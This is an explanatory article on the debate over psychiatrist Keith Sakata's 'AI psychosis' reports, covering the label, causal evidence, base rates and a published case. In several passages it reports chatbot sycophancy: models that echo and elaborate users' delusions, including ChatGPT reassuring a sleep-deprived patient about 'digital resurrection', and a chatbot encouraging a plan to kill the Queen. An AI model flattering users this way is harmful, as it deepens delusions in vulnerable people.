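# Criticism of Keith Sakata's "AI psychosis" reports: causation and evidence

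## What did Keith Sakata report, and is "AI psychosis" a diagnosis?

"AI psychosis" is an informal name for psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that appear or get worse while a person is using an AI chatbot heavily. The phrase spread through news reports and social media during 2025. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was among the clinicians reporters quoted most about it. He wrote on X in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people hospitalized that year "after losing touch with reality because of AI". Psychiatrists, philosophers and journalists have since argued over whether the name is a good one and what reports like his can show about cause.

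The discussion began before Sakata's post. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard asked in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. The label "AI psychosis" was also already in use, and had appeared in Time's headline for Hart's *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (2025) six days before Sakata posted. Sakata, a hospital doctor, added a case count under his own name when most of the public evidence came from users and their relatives.

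Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It is a set of symptoms, not one illness, and can include delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence), hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganized thinking. Sakata explained in a Washington Post report, *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer), that drug use, trauma, sleep deprivation, fever or a condition like schizophrenia can trigger it.

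Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, note that the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, usually list the features of psychosis without defining it. The textbook definition of delusion also doesn't clearly distinguish delusions from religious conviction, superstition or conspiracy belief. Some of the disagreement about AI psychosis comes from these older problems of definition.

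The third term is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) trace it to training. Developers tune a model towards answers that human raters score highly, and raters tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs, whether or not those answers are true. A chatbot may therefore agree, at any hour, with a half-formed delusion that a friend would have objected to.

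### The thread of 11 August 2025

Sakata's thread combined a case report with a theory. Dupré described the theory that same week in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, an article for the news site Futurism. In this theory, the brain predicts what reality will be, checks the prediction against what happens, and revises its beliefs. "Psychosis happens when the 'update' step fails," Sakata wrote, and chatbots "slip right into that vulnerability".

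Sakata called the chatbot a "hallucinatory mirror". A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting the next word from its training data and what the user has typed. Training it for user approval also makes it sycophantic. A user who asks the chatbot to check an odd idea against reality may therefore get the same idea back, longer and better phrased, and then repeat the exchange.

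This summarizes one of several theories of how delusions form. The theory would explain why a flattering chatbot might be worse for such a person than a television. Sakata's cases don't test it, because he reported that the patients had become psychotic and had been talking to chatbots, but did not report measuring how any of them revised their beliefs.

The thread also gives two accounts of cause. It opens with people losing touch with reality "because of AI". Further down, Sakata wrote that, as far as is known, AI does not cause psychosis but "unmasks" it, and that delusions take their themes from the surrounding culture. He summarized AI as "the trigger" but "not the gun", and added that most of the patients had other stressors: sleep loss, drugs or mood episodes.

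These claims are hard to reconcile. "Because of AI" suggests that the patients would have stayed well without it. "Unmasks" suggests that the illness was already there and would probably have shown itself some other way. "Trigger" falls between the two, since it suggests an existing risk that might have stayed dormant for years. The most charitable reading is that the chatbot helped bring on these episodes when they happened, in people who were already at risk, but doesn't create a psychotic disorder on its own. That position is coherent, but readers have to piece it together from several posts, and anyone who saw only the first one got the strongest version of the claim.

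In interviews, Sakata kept to the weaker claim. TBPN Digest's *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025) summarizes a conversation of 13 August, two days after the thread, in which he separated causation from correlation and described AI as speeding up episodes in people who were already vulnerable. Later that month he was blunter in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, saying, "A.I. isn't causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities." He said the chatbot was "accelerating and intensifying the severity". This qualification was in his thread from the first day, so he did not add it under pressure from critics.

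He made his position unclear again in the same interview by comparing chatbots to cigarettes, which do not give every smoker lung cancer but raise the risk. Epidemiologists call smoking a cause of lung cancer for that reason. If AI works "the same way", as he put it, then AI is a cause of psychosis in the ordinary medical sense, and his disclaimer a few lines earlier is too strong.

### The twelve patients

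The figure of 12 counts only Sakata's own patients, as TBPN Digest notes, not all cases at UCSF or in San Francisco. Sources differ on the period it covers. The thread says 2025, of which a little over seven months had passed, TBPN Digest says "the past year", and Awesome Capital's *AI Psychosis* (2025) says "just a few months". According to Slashdot's *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, a later Wall Street Journal report adds three people he treated as outpatients.

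Sakata was a psychiatry resident, a qualified doctor still in specialist training, though headlines called him a psychiatrist or a research psychiatrist. According to Awesome Capital, he was in his fourth year, normally the last in American psychiatry. Slow Boring reports that he also tested language models for dangerous behaviour and advised on safety benchmarks. Neither his trainee status nor his work in the technology industry counts against what he saw on the ward, but the technology work helps explain why he was asking patients about chatbots when many of his colleagues probably were not.

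Sakata's details about the patients are scattered across half a dozen interviews and articles. Slow Boring reported that all 12 had severe psychotic symptoms, had been medically screened and were psychiatric inpatients, and that they made up a fairly small fraction of the people he treats. Most were men between 18 and 45, often in fields like engineering, according to *San Francisco psychiatrist warns of rise in AI psychosis cases*, a second-hand summary of what he told Business Insider.

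Many of the patients had well-known risk factors. Slow Boring lists mental illness, substance use, pregnancy and infection. Sakata wrote in an essay that Awesome Capital quotes, "AI was not the only thing at play with these patients." Some had recently lost a job, had used alcohol or stimulants, or had a mood disorder. Stress, poor sleep and isolation were common in the days before they got worse.

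They had in common long, absorbing chatbot use that ran to hundreds of messages. In one case, a discussion of quantum mechanics began normally and then turned into something else. Sakata told the Wall Street Journal that the technology might not introduce the delusion. Instead, he said, the user presents it as reality, and the computer accepts it and reflects it back. He called chatbots "complicit in cycling that delusion".

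Most of the patients told Sakata about their chatbot use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and showed him transcripts on their phones or, in one case, a printout. For the rest, he relied on family members, who said that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the break with reality. The transcripts are much stronger evidence because they preserve what the chatbot wrote and usually when. Relatives' accounts are also useful, particularly on the order of events, but relatives often notice an illness late, and by the time they spoke to Sakata they were looking for an explanation.

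Sakata does not appear to have published the 12 cases as a series in a medical journal. Four other doctors at his institution, UCSF, published a separate report on a single patient with new-onset psychosis (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls that report probably the first clinical description of such a case in a peer-reviewed journal. For Sakata's 12 patients, outsiders have no list of each patient's diagnoses and drug tests, and no dates for when the symptoms and the heavy chatbot use each began.

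### The dispute over the name

Nobody in this dispute considers "AI psychosis" an established diagnosis. Ashleigh Golden, a Stanford psychologist, told the Washington Post that it was "not in any clinical diagnostic manual", though she thought people had coined it for a real and worrying pattern. Sakata told Business Insider, "I use the phrase 'AI psychosis,' but it's not a clinical term," and said that "we really just don't have the words for what we're seeing." The open questions are whether the phrase misleads people and whether it should ever become a diagnosis.

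Robert Hart's WIRED article *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*, published on 18 September 2025, is the best-known discussion of the first question. In it, James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, objected to the word "psychosis". He said that the reported cases involve almost only delusions and that "AI delusional disorder" would describe them better.

The case literature mostly supports Sakata. According to Futurism, a King's College London review of more than a dozen cases found clear delusions without the hallucinations and disordered thought typical of schizophrenia. Au Yeung and colleagues went through the diagnostic manuals' symptom lists one by one and reached a similar conclusion. In the reports they drew on, hallucinations are rare and often amount to a user attributing a voice or an intention to text on a screen. Jumbled speech is not prominent. Patients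 withdraw from other people but engage intensely with the chatbot. They willingly let it make decisions for them, whereas a person with schizophrenia may feel that an outside force is controlling them.

MacCabe's point may not apply to Sakata's patients. He was talking about published reports, many of which come from journalists. Sakata's 12 patients were ill enough to be hospitalized, and severely ill inpatients may well have a fuller range of symptoms than people who tell their stories to newspapers. We can't tell whether these patients did without a list of each one's symptoms. Because a delusion is itself a psychotic symptom, MacCabe's point is about precision, and he was not denying that the people in the reports are unwell.

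Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told WIRED that a new label was premature and cited two earlier examples. One was pediatric bipolar disorder, which American doctors diagnosed in rapidly growing numbers of children from the 1990s, many of whom were later thought to have been misdiagnosed. The other was "excited delirium", a supposed syndrome that officials used to explain deaths in police custody and that American medical bodies have since disowned. In both cases, doctors and officials acted on a label before there was enough evidence for it. The comparison is a bit strained, because doctors cannot yet enter "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis, but it is a fair warning about what could happen if the phrase becomes one.

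Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident and computational scientist at UCSF who co-wrote the published case with three others, objects to the label's implication about cause. He said in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that it implies AI is directly causing the psychosis, "which may not be true"; heavy chatbot use could, for instance, be an early symptom. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Au Yeung and colleagues also use that term for the clinical phenomenon and reserve "AI psychosis" for the popular label.

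The two papers from 2026 address the larger question of whether "AI psychosis" is a sound category at all. Nielsen and Osler argue that it isn't, because neither the content of the delusions nor their form is a good basis for one. The delusions all involve AI, but delusions with the same content can occur in different illnesses. A conviction that the neighbours are spying, for example, can occur in delusional disorder, schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. Messianic, grandiose, persecutory and romantic forms of delusion also already occur in many disorders. A category based on either content or form would group patients whom doctors need to distinguish.

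The term may also be meant to name a cause, as in the variant "AI-induced psychosis". Nielsen and Osler reply that mental illness rarely has a single cause of this kind, and that one might as well speak of "job loss psychosis". Their example applies to Sakata's patients, some of whom had recently lost a job.

They are equally doubtful about the comparison with *folie à deux*, the old diagnosis for a delusion that passes from a psychotic person to a close companion, because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. They are criticizing other researchers, but Sakata drew the same parallel in Slow Boring. Their objection applies only partly to his version, in which the patient arrives with the beginnings of the delusion and the chatbot builds on it, but the comparison still fails for the same reason if taken literally.

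Au Yeung and colleagues are more sympathetic to a new category but don't endorse one. They suggest that a recognized name could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots when they assess a first psychosis, give researchers shared criteria for counting cases, and put pressure on developers and regulators. The phenomenon is also arguably new, because people have long had delusions about machines, but earlier machines did not help produce the content of those delusions. However, they caution that the evidence is thin, that the term implies an unproven causal claim, and that it carries stigma. They also note that existing diagnoses, such as the ICD-11's acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already cover some of these episodes, with chatbot use recorded as a stressor.

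The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both find the novelty in the exchange between user and chatbot more than in the resulting symptoms, and Nielsen and Osler even concede that a provocative phrase may be useful for holding companies to account. The papers disagree about how much usefulness should count. Au Yeung and colleagues observe that psychiatric diagnoses have sometimes been useful without being valid, that is, without picking out a distinct condition. Nielsen and Osler consider a diagnosis that blurs distinct conditions a clinical risk, whatever its effect on public awareness. On the present evidence, Nielsen and Osler have the stronger case, at least on what belongs in the diagnostic manuals, because a doctor can ask a patient about ChatGPT and record the answer without a new diagnosis.

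They criticized a 2025 paper, also led by Au Yeung, for defining AI psychosis as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense chatbot use. That definition would include an anxious person who starts sleeping badly. This criticism is now somewhat weaker because *An Echo Chamber of One* limits its definition to psychotic symptoms.

Sakata's views differ little from those of most of these people. In the WIRED article he treated "AI psychosis" as useful shorthand that can mislead, and described AI as an "accelerant" rather than as grounds for a new diagnosis. He therefore agrees with Vasan and with Nielsen and Osler on whether this is a new disorder, and his view of the cause is very close to Sarma's. He has also used his own alternative term, "A.I.-aided psychosis". He and MacCabe may disagree over the word "psychosis", but that depends on symptoms that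 Sakata has not published. The remaining complaint is more about his conduct than his views, because he thinks the phrase can mislead and yet used it before a very large audience, beside the words "because of AI".

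## Can one clinician's twelve patients show that chatbots caused psychosis?

Whether people lost touch with reality "because of AI" depends on what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers compare heavy chatbot users with people of similar age, health and habits who did not use chatbots heavily. If psychosis is clearly more common among the heavy users, and the groups are otherwise alike, chatbots are probably a cause.

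The comparison needs four numbers: how many heavy users became psychotic, how many did not, and the same two counts for everyone else. Sakata's 12 patients contribute to the first number, and he has published nothing on the other three. All 12 had long chatbot conversations, but he picked them out because of their chatbot use, so they were bound to have it in common.

A handful of cases can occasionally come close to establishing a cause. Doctors were first able to link the drug thalidomide to birth defects from small clusters of babies because the limb malformations almost never occurred otherwise. Psychosis is far more common than those malformations and has many known causes.

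Cases like Sakata's can still provide early warning of harm. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, point out that severe or unusual harms often come to light in case reports and news stories before any formal study. They reviewed 71 news articles covering 36 cases of psychiatric crisis after chatbot use, and presented the patterns they found only as hypotheses. Just 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, whereas Sakata listed several in his original thread. His cases also suggest hypotheses that a larger study could test, such as that the risk rises with the length of the conversation or falls mainly on people who were already vulnerable.

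### Who reaches the ward, and who asks about AI

Selection bias arises when the cases someone observes aren't typical of all the relevant cases. A hospital psychiatrist sees people who became ill enough to be admitted, but not the heavy chatbot users who stay well or who have a strange few weeks and recover at home. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of possible mechanisms, raises this objection to the reported cases in general. It notes that nobody knows how many intensive users come to no harm, and that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

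Sakata's work on language models gave him a reason to ask about chatbots, which probably affected his count too. A colleague who never asked might have recorded the same patient as a case of mania or stimulant use. Sakata could therefore report more AI cases than another doctor even if their patients were identical.

Sakata pointed out in the TBPN Digest interview that the figure covers only his own patients, which is a fair reply to anyone who treats 12 as a total. But this doesn't help show that chatbots caused the psychosis, because even a count of every such patient in San Francisco would lack a comparison group.

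Sakata told Slow Boring that doctors should ask about AI use the way they ask about alcohol or sleep. If they asked nearly every patient about chatbots, as they do about alcohol, they would learn how many psychotic patients hardly use them and how many other patients use them for hours a day without becoming psychotic. That is most of the information needed to compare the two groups. Until doctors do this, inconsistent asking and recording will distort even large studies. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, which drew on the records of a whole hospital system, lists this problem among its limitations.

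John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis and directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, had the opposite experience to Sakata's. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, he expected many patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but they did not come. He said his field was not seeing people arrive at hospital saying AI had caused their illness, and he felt comfortable calling new psychosis triggered by AI very rare.

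Torous's observation deserves more weight than most doctors' would, since a specialist in both psychosis and technology would probably ask patients about chatbots. But few patients would say that AI had caused their delusion, because people believe their delusions. Sakata learned about the chatbots from phones and relatives. Some people affected may also never reach a clinic. A psychiatry resident who had written sceptically about the subject conceded this in a comment on *Folie à Machine*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, writing that the usual examples were not patients one would expect to see in an emergency room.

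Finding no cases in one clinic also doesn't rule out an uncommon effect. If a clinic asked 300 patients with psychosis about chatbots and found no cases, the true share could still be as high as 1 in 100, by a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of patients). Torous gave no such count, and he didn't say that he had seen no cases. His report is decent evidence against a large number of cases in Boston, but weak evidence against an uncommon effect. Sakata's 12 were a small fraction of the people he treats, so both men may have described their own wards accurately.

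### Other causes, and the order of events

Sakata's patients had many confounders, which are other factors that could explain an apparent effect of chatbot use. These included lost sleep, drugs, mood episodes and lost jobs. All of these can contribute to psychosis, and they can also leave a person awake at night with little to do but use a chatbot. Psychosis and heavy chatbot use would then occur together even if chatbots were harmless.

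*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a patient of this kind at Dartmouth's hospital, a 41-year-old man who called the police because he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him for his work with AI. His delusions were all about AI, but he also had a history of psychosis brought on by cannabis and anabolic steroids. A urine test confirmed cannabis use, and his hormone levels pointed to steroids. Without those tests, or if his father had said less, he might have looked like a clear case of AI psychosis.

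Caldwell and Ho attributed much of his condition to drugs, but thought AI had probably made it worse because he was giving up sleep to work with it. This complicates the objection, because sleep loss is a rival explanation for psychosis only when it has another cause and comes first, as with a night shift or a crying baby. If the chatbot keeps the person awake, sleep loss is one of the ways it does harm, and a researcher who adjusted for sleep loss would remove part of the chatbot's effect. In his public accounts, Sakata doesn't say which of these applied to each patient.

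The best evidence that chatbots helped cause psychosis in Sakata's patients may be how quickly symptoms worsened. In several cases, they seemed to intensify over only a few days of sustained chatbot use, according to a Medscape article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital. Sakata had checked the patients' histories with families, roommates and outpatient clinicians. The article contrasts this with a Yale study in which an average of about 22 months passed between the first changes and a full psychotic episode. The contrast is suggestive, but mania and stimulants can also produce psychosis within days, and some of these patients had mood disorders or had used stimulants. Patients could also have been declining slowly for many months before the rapid worsening without anyone noticing.

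Sarma objects that the illness may lead to the chatbot use, which is known as reverse causation. He told UCSF (2026) about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a sign of the mania rather than its cause, and heavy chatbot use could likewise be a sign of illness. Someone entering a manic or psychotic episode may sleep little, have urgent ideas and wear out friends' patience, while a chatbot will respond at any hour. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) adds that people in the early stages of psychosis may seek out AI companionship because they are lonely or find other people difficult.

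Dated transcripts can partly test whether a chatbot caused a patient's psychosis. The conversation about quantum mechanics, for example, became in Sakata's words "something almost religious". That change could appear whether the chatbot gradually led a healthy man astray or he was falling ill anyway, since illness would make his own messages stranger whatever the replies were. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how he was sleeping and behaving offline. Sarma and his colleagues are planning a study that compares patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which may at least show whether the conversations or the patients' condition changed first.

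Sarma also accepts that a chatbot might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it, as sleep loss and some drugs can. In UCSF Magazine, he called this unlikely for a person with no risk factors but said nobody knows for sure. He also describes a middle possibility, that the illness would have developed anyway but the chatbot made it start sooner or made it worse.

Sakata's interviews mostly describe this middle possibility, which he has tended to present as a retreat from claims about cause. Futurism quoted his line that AI is "the trigger" but "not the gun" as a caution about cause, but the line is itself a causal claim. If AI was the trigger, the episode would not have happened when it did without AI. Sakata is right to deny that AI was the only cause or the underlying one, but calling it the trigger requires the same kind of comparison as saying "because of AI".

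Sakata has also said that AI is "accelerating" psychosis and that it can "supercharge vulnerabilities". The second phrase comes from a Mashable interview and is repeated in AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary*, a reference page for health reporters. To support either claim, he would need patients with similar diagnoses and drug histories who did not use chatbots, and who fell ill later or less severely. He has presumably treated many people with similar histories who did not use chatbots, so he may be able to make a rough comparison, but he doesn't appear to have published one.

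### Four meanings of "caused"

Much of the confusion comes from using "caused" for several different effects. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and Torous proposed separating these effects with a typology based on the chatbot's role. The chatbot can be a catalyst that sets off new symptoms, an amplifier that worsens existing ones, a co-author that helps build a delusional story that leads to action, or an object that the delusion is about. Each role implies a different answer about what would have happened without the chatbot.

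| Role | What the chatbot changes | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Whether the person becomes psychotic | No episode |
| Amplifier | How severe the episode is, or how soon it comes | A milder or later episode |
| Co-author | What the person does about the delusion | Perhaps a delusion, but not the same plan |
| Object | The theme of the delusion | Much the same illness with another theme |

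Torous gave the Harvard Gazette an example of the object role: a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that the chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably develop without the chatbot. His example of the amplifier role is a patient who is managing a diagnosed illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. For the co-author role, he cited a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his plan. He considers the catalyst role the truest form of AI psychosis and "very hard to prove".

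Under this scheme, Sakata's opening post describes catalysts, while "accelerating and intensifying" describes amplifiers. The amplifier role fits many of his patients better, given their histories. Others are hard to place because Torous and Lehrer distinguish the two roles differently in their summaries of the typology. Torous describes a catalyst case as one with no previous history of psychotic illness. Lehrer, in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, an essay on a discussion he hosted with psychiatrists and journalists, says the catalyst acts on a "previously healthy user". His example is a father with no psychiatric history who asked a chatbot about pi and, over more than 300 hours, developed a delusion about mathematics that could alter reality. A patient with depression who had never been psychotic could therefore be a catalyst case under Torous's description but not under Lehrer's.

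### A case with the chat logs

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old patient, Ms. A, who had never had psychosis or mania. But she had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She worked in medicine, had experience with language models, and understood how they work.

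She started using ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but others were about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before. She wanted to know whether there was an AI version of him that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", and reassured her that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, speaking rapidly and believing that ChatGPT was testing her.

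Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped the delusion to form, and was more than a passive theme in it, as television often is. The logs support that conclusion, but they don't show what two nights without sleep, on a stimulant, would have done to her without the chatbot. The on-call shift that kept her up the first night came before the chatbot conversations, so it is a rival explanation, but the chatbot may be part of the reason she didn't sleep the second night. The idea that she was "supposed to find" her brother also appears in her own questions, so she may have had it before the conversations began.

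Her recovery is just as hard to interpret, because more than one thing changed at once. Doctors tried several antipsychotics, stopped the stimulant and tapered the antidepressant, and the hospital stay presumably interrupted her nights with ChatGPT. Her delusions resolved fully, and she went home after seven days. Bipolar disorder remained a possible diagnosis. If she has it, she might eventually have had a manic episode without ChatGPT, and antidepressants can trigger one.

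Ms. A later relapsed, but this does not settle whether ChatGPT caused her psychosis. When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a reaction, they stop it and see whether the patient improves, and they suspect it much more strongly if the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, and three months after her discharge she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. But her outpatient psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both the stimulant and the antidepressant, and she had just lost sleep to air travel. Any one of these changes might have caused the relapse, or it might have taken all of them.

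Augustin and colleagues summarize the case as a relapse when Ms. A resumed using the chatbot after stopping antipsychotics, which leaves out the stimulant and the lost sleep. Pierre and colleagues see the second episode as some support for the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. ChatGPT had by then moved to GPT-5, which Ms. A found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Their inference slightly understates the chatbot's role, because the delusion that returned was the one GPT-4o had helped her build, and a second episode may need a weaker trigger than a first.

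Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. Few people would disagree, including Sakata. To learn how much the chatbot contributed, her doctors would have had to change one factor at a time, and no responsible doctor would reintroduce a suspected trigger to see whether a patient became psychotic again. Pierre and colleagues had her messages, her prescriptions and the dates of both admissions, but could not separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the stimulant and lost sleep. Sakata has published no such records for any of his 12 patients.

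## Could these be ordinary cases of psychosis with a new theme?

Many people become psychotic every year for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots, and some of them will be ChatGPT users anyway. A psychiatry resident in Britain raised this objection in a discussion on LessWrong. The resident thought acute psychosis was so common, with or without chatbots, that it would take "much more evidence" to show that chatbots make a difference. The resident had not met or heard of any patient at either hospital in their city whose psychosis colleagues blamed on a chatbot. The resident was arguing with other users of the forum, not with Sakata, but the objection also applies to his 12 patients.

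### How many cases to expect by chance

When another user asked for a number, the resident cited a rate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) calculated that rate by pooling the results of earlier studies. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025. If they developed psychosis at the pooled rate, there would be about 213,000 new cases among them each year even if chatbots had no effect.

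The resident also wrote that about 1 person in 250 has psychosis at any given time. *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues* (Moreno-Küstner, Martín and Pastor, 2018) reports a similar median of 3.89 per 1,000 across the studies it reviewed. At 1 in 250, ChatGPT's 800 million users would include about 3.2 million people with psychosis.

These figures are rough. Of the 177 studies Jongsma and colleagues found, 79% were done in Europe and only two in Africa, and rates varied widely from place to place. Their main figure also leaves out psychosis caused by drugs, so it might miss someone like the Dartmouth patient who used cannabis and steroids. Heavy chatbot users may also not be typical of the population. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of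 1,003 young adults in which those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use generative AI intensively. If that is true in general, coincidence would produce more cases among heavy users than the average rate implies.

The same calculation works for San Francisco, Sakata's city. It has a little over 800,000 people, so somewhat more than 200 would develop psychosis in an ordinary year. If a third of residents used a chatbot regularly, about 70 of those new patients would be chatbot users by coincidence, not counting people whose existing illness had flared up. Sakata's patients were mostly men between 18 and 45, which is also a common profile for psychosis. Jongsma and colleagues found a rate 44% higher in men than in women, and earlier research had found a higher risk in young people.

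### Possible signs in a chat

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, which was about 560,000 people in 2025. ChatGPT had grown to 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Russian news report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026).

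| | 800 million weekly users (2025) | 1.2 billion weekly users (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of psychosis in a year, at 26.6 per 100,000 | 213,000 | 319,000 |
| People with ongoing psychosis, at 1 in 250 | 3.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, at 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000, if the 2025 share still holds |

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 users can look alarming or reassuring, depending on the comparison. It is more than a hundred times the number who would develop psychosis for the first time in any one week, which is about 4,100 of the 800 million users at the pooled rate. But it is less than a fifth of the 3.2 million who would have ongoing psychosis in the same week.

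Neither comparison is sound, because OpenAI was looking for signs in messages and the epidemiologists were counting diagnoses. OpenAI's category includes mania, which can occur without psychosis. The estimate would also miss a psychotic person whose messages that week showed no signs of it. False alarms are a bigger problem. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be mistakes. The estimate also doesn't distinguish people whose symptoms ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill when they opened it.

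OpenAI warned that its estimate might change materially, but it does not appear to have published a newer one. Au Yeung and colleagues were still using the 2025 figure in August 2026 and noted that it had no external validation.

### What coincidence leaves unexplained

The base-rate argument does show that many chatbot users would enter psychiatric hospitals every year even if chatbots had no effect. A report that someone used ChatGPT and then became psychotic is therefore almost no evidence that ChatGPT was the cause, just as a similar report about a Gmail user would be almost no evidence against Gmail.

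Sakata's evidence is somewhat better than that, because his patients' chatbot conversations were related to their delusions. To judge whether 12 such patients is surprising, we would need to know how often psychotic patients have such conversations when the chatbot does nothing to encourage the delusion. Nobody has measured that, although Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that hospital researchers have started to count AI-related cases in patient records.

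The LessWrong discussion quoted an estimate meant to get around this. Its author put the share of people prone to religious delusions at 1 in 444, so that a billion weekly chatbot users would include about 2.25 million of them. He or she then assumed that 10,000 users, or 1 in 100,000, had come to believe a chatbot was God, and concluded that the number was unsurprising. The author admitted that the 10,000 was a guess based on news coverage. Even if the guess is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation would give the same result whether chatbots had caused all of those beliefs or none of them.

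A high base rate can also hide a real effect. Suppose chatbots raised the number of new cases among 800 million users by 5%. That would be more than 10,000 extra people a year, but the statistical uncertainty in the pooled rate alone puts the expected number of cases anywhere from 176,000 to 254,000, and the increase would be too small to notice at any single hospital. If chatbots mainly make episodes more severe, as Sakata usually says, the number of new cases might not change. A doubling would be much easier to notice, and Torous never saw the wave of patients he expected.

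Another LessWrong user replied that acute psychosis is the wrong thing to count, because many people who worry about chatbots are thinking of a milder decline in someone's reasoning. That may be so, but milder symptoms have an even higher base rate, so the effect of chatbots would be even harder to pick out. In a Dutch survey of 7,076 people that the resident cited, 1.5% had a diagnosable psychotic disorder, while 17.5% had at least one psychotic or psychosis-like symptom.

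### From the air loom to the algorithm

The resident also argued that a delusion about ChatGPT is not evidence that ChatGPT caused it. If a patient says that flying alien chimpanzees have taken his kidneys to feed a goldfish, nobody blames chimpanzees for his illness.

Machines have featured in delusions for at least two centuries. In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem Hospital, described a patient named James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. The Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk wrote in 1919 about patients who attributed their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations to an "influencing machine". Bokhari and colleagues note in their review of this history that Tausk's patients drew on the most advanced technology of their day, but that the machines still seemed inexplicable, almost mystical.

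In the records of 120 patients in Slovenia between 1881 and 2000, delusions of influence and control became significantly more common after people adopted radio and television. American hospital records from 1913 to 1999 show a similar rise in technological themes. Canadian doctors described a delusion about the internet in 1997, and later reports described internet delusions even in patients with no experience of computers. Those patients must have picked up the theme from the culture rather than from using the technology.

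The largest recent study in the review covers 228 adults who attended an American outpatient programme for psychosis between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 (52%) had delusions involving technology. The odds of such a delusion rose by about 15% a year, which would roughly triple them over eight years. However, the margin of error also allows for almost no rise. Most of that period was before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Because technology was already such a common theme, some patients would be bound to have delusions about AI once it was widely discussed.

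Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity, meaning that the surrounding culture shapes what an illness looks like without causing it. Sakata made the same point in his thread, but he also believes that the conversation itself makes the illness worse, which the resident doubts.

The history doesn't settle whether these are ordinary cases of psychosis with a new theme. Bokhari and colleagues warn that the argument from history can become circular, because any new technology that appears in a delusion seems to confirm it. A fair test would require predicting which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies, and they know of no study that has done so. Two centuries of delusions about air looms and radios show that a machine can feature in a delusion without having caused it, but they don't show that every machine is equally harmless.

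The German psychiatrists Hirjak and Fuchs proposed in 2010 that modern technology does more than give old fears new names. They suggested that it suits psychotic experience unusually well because its workings are hidden, it acts at a distance, it easily produces illusions and it makes mental processes seem like physical things. They based this on three cases, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding.

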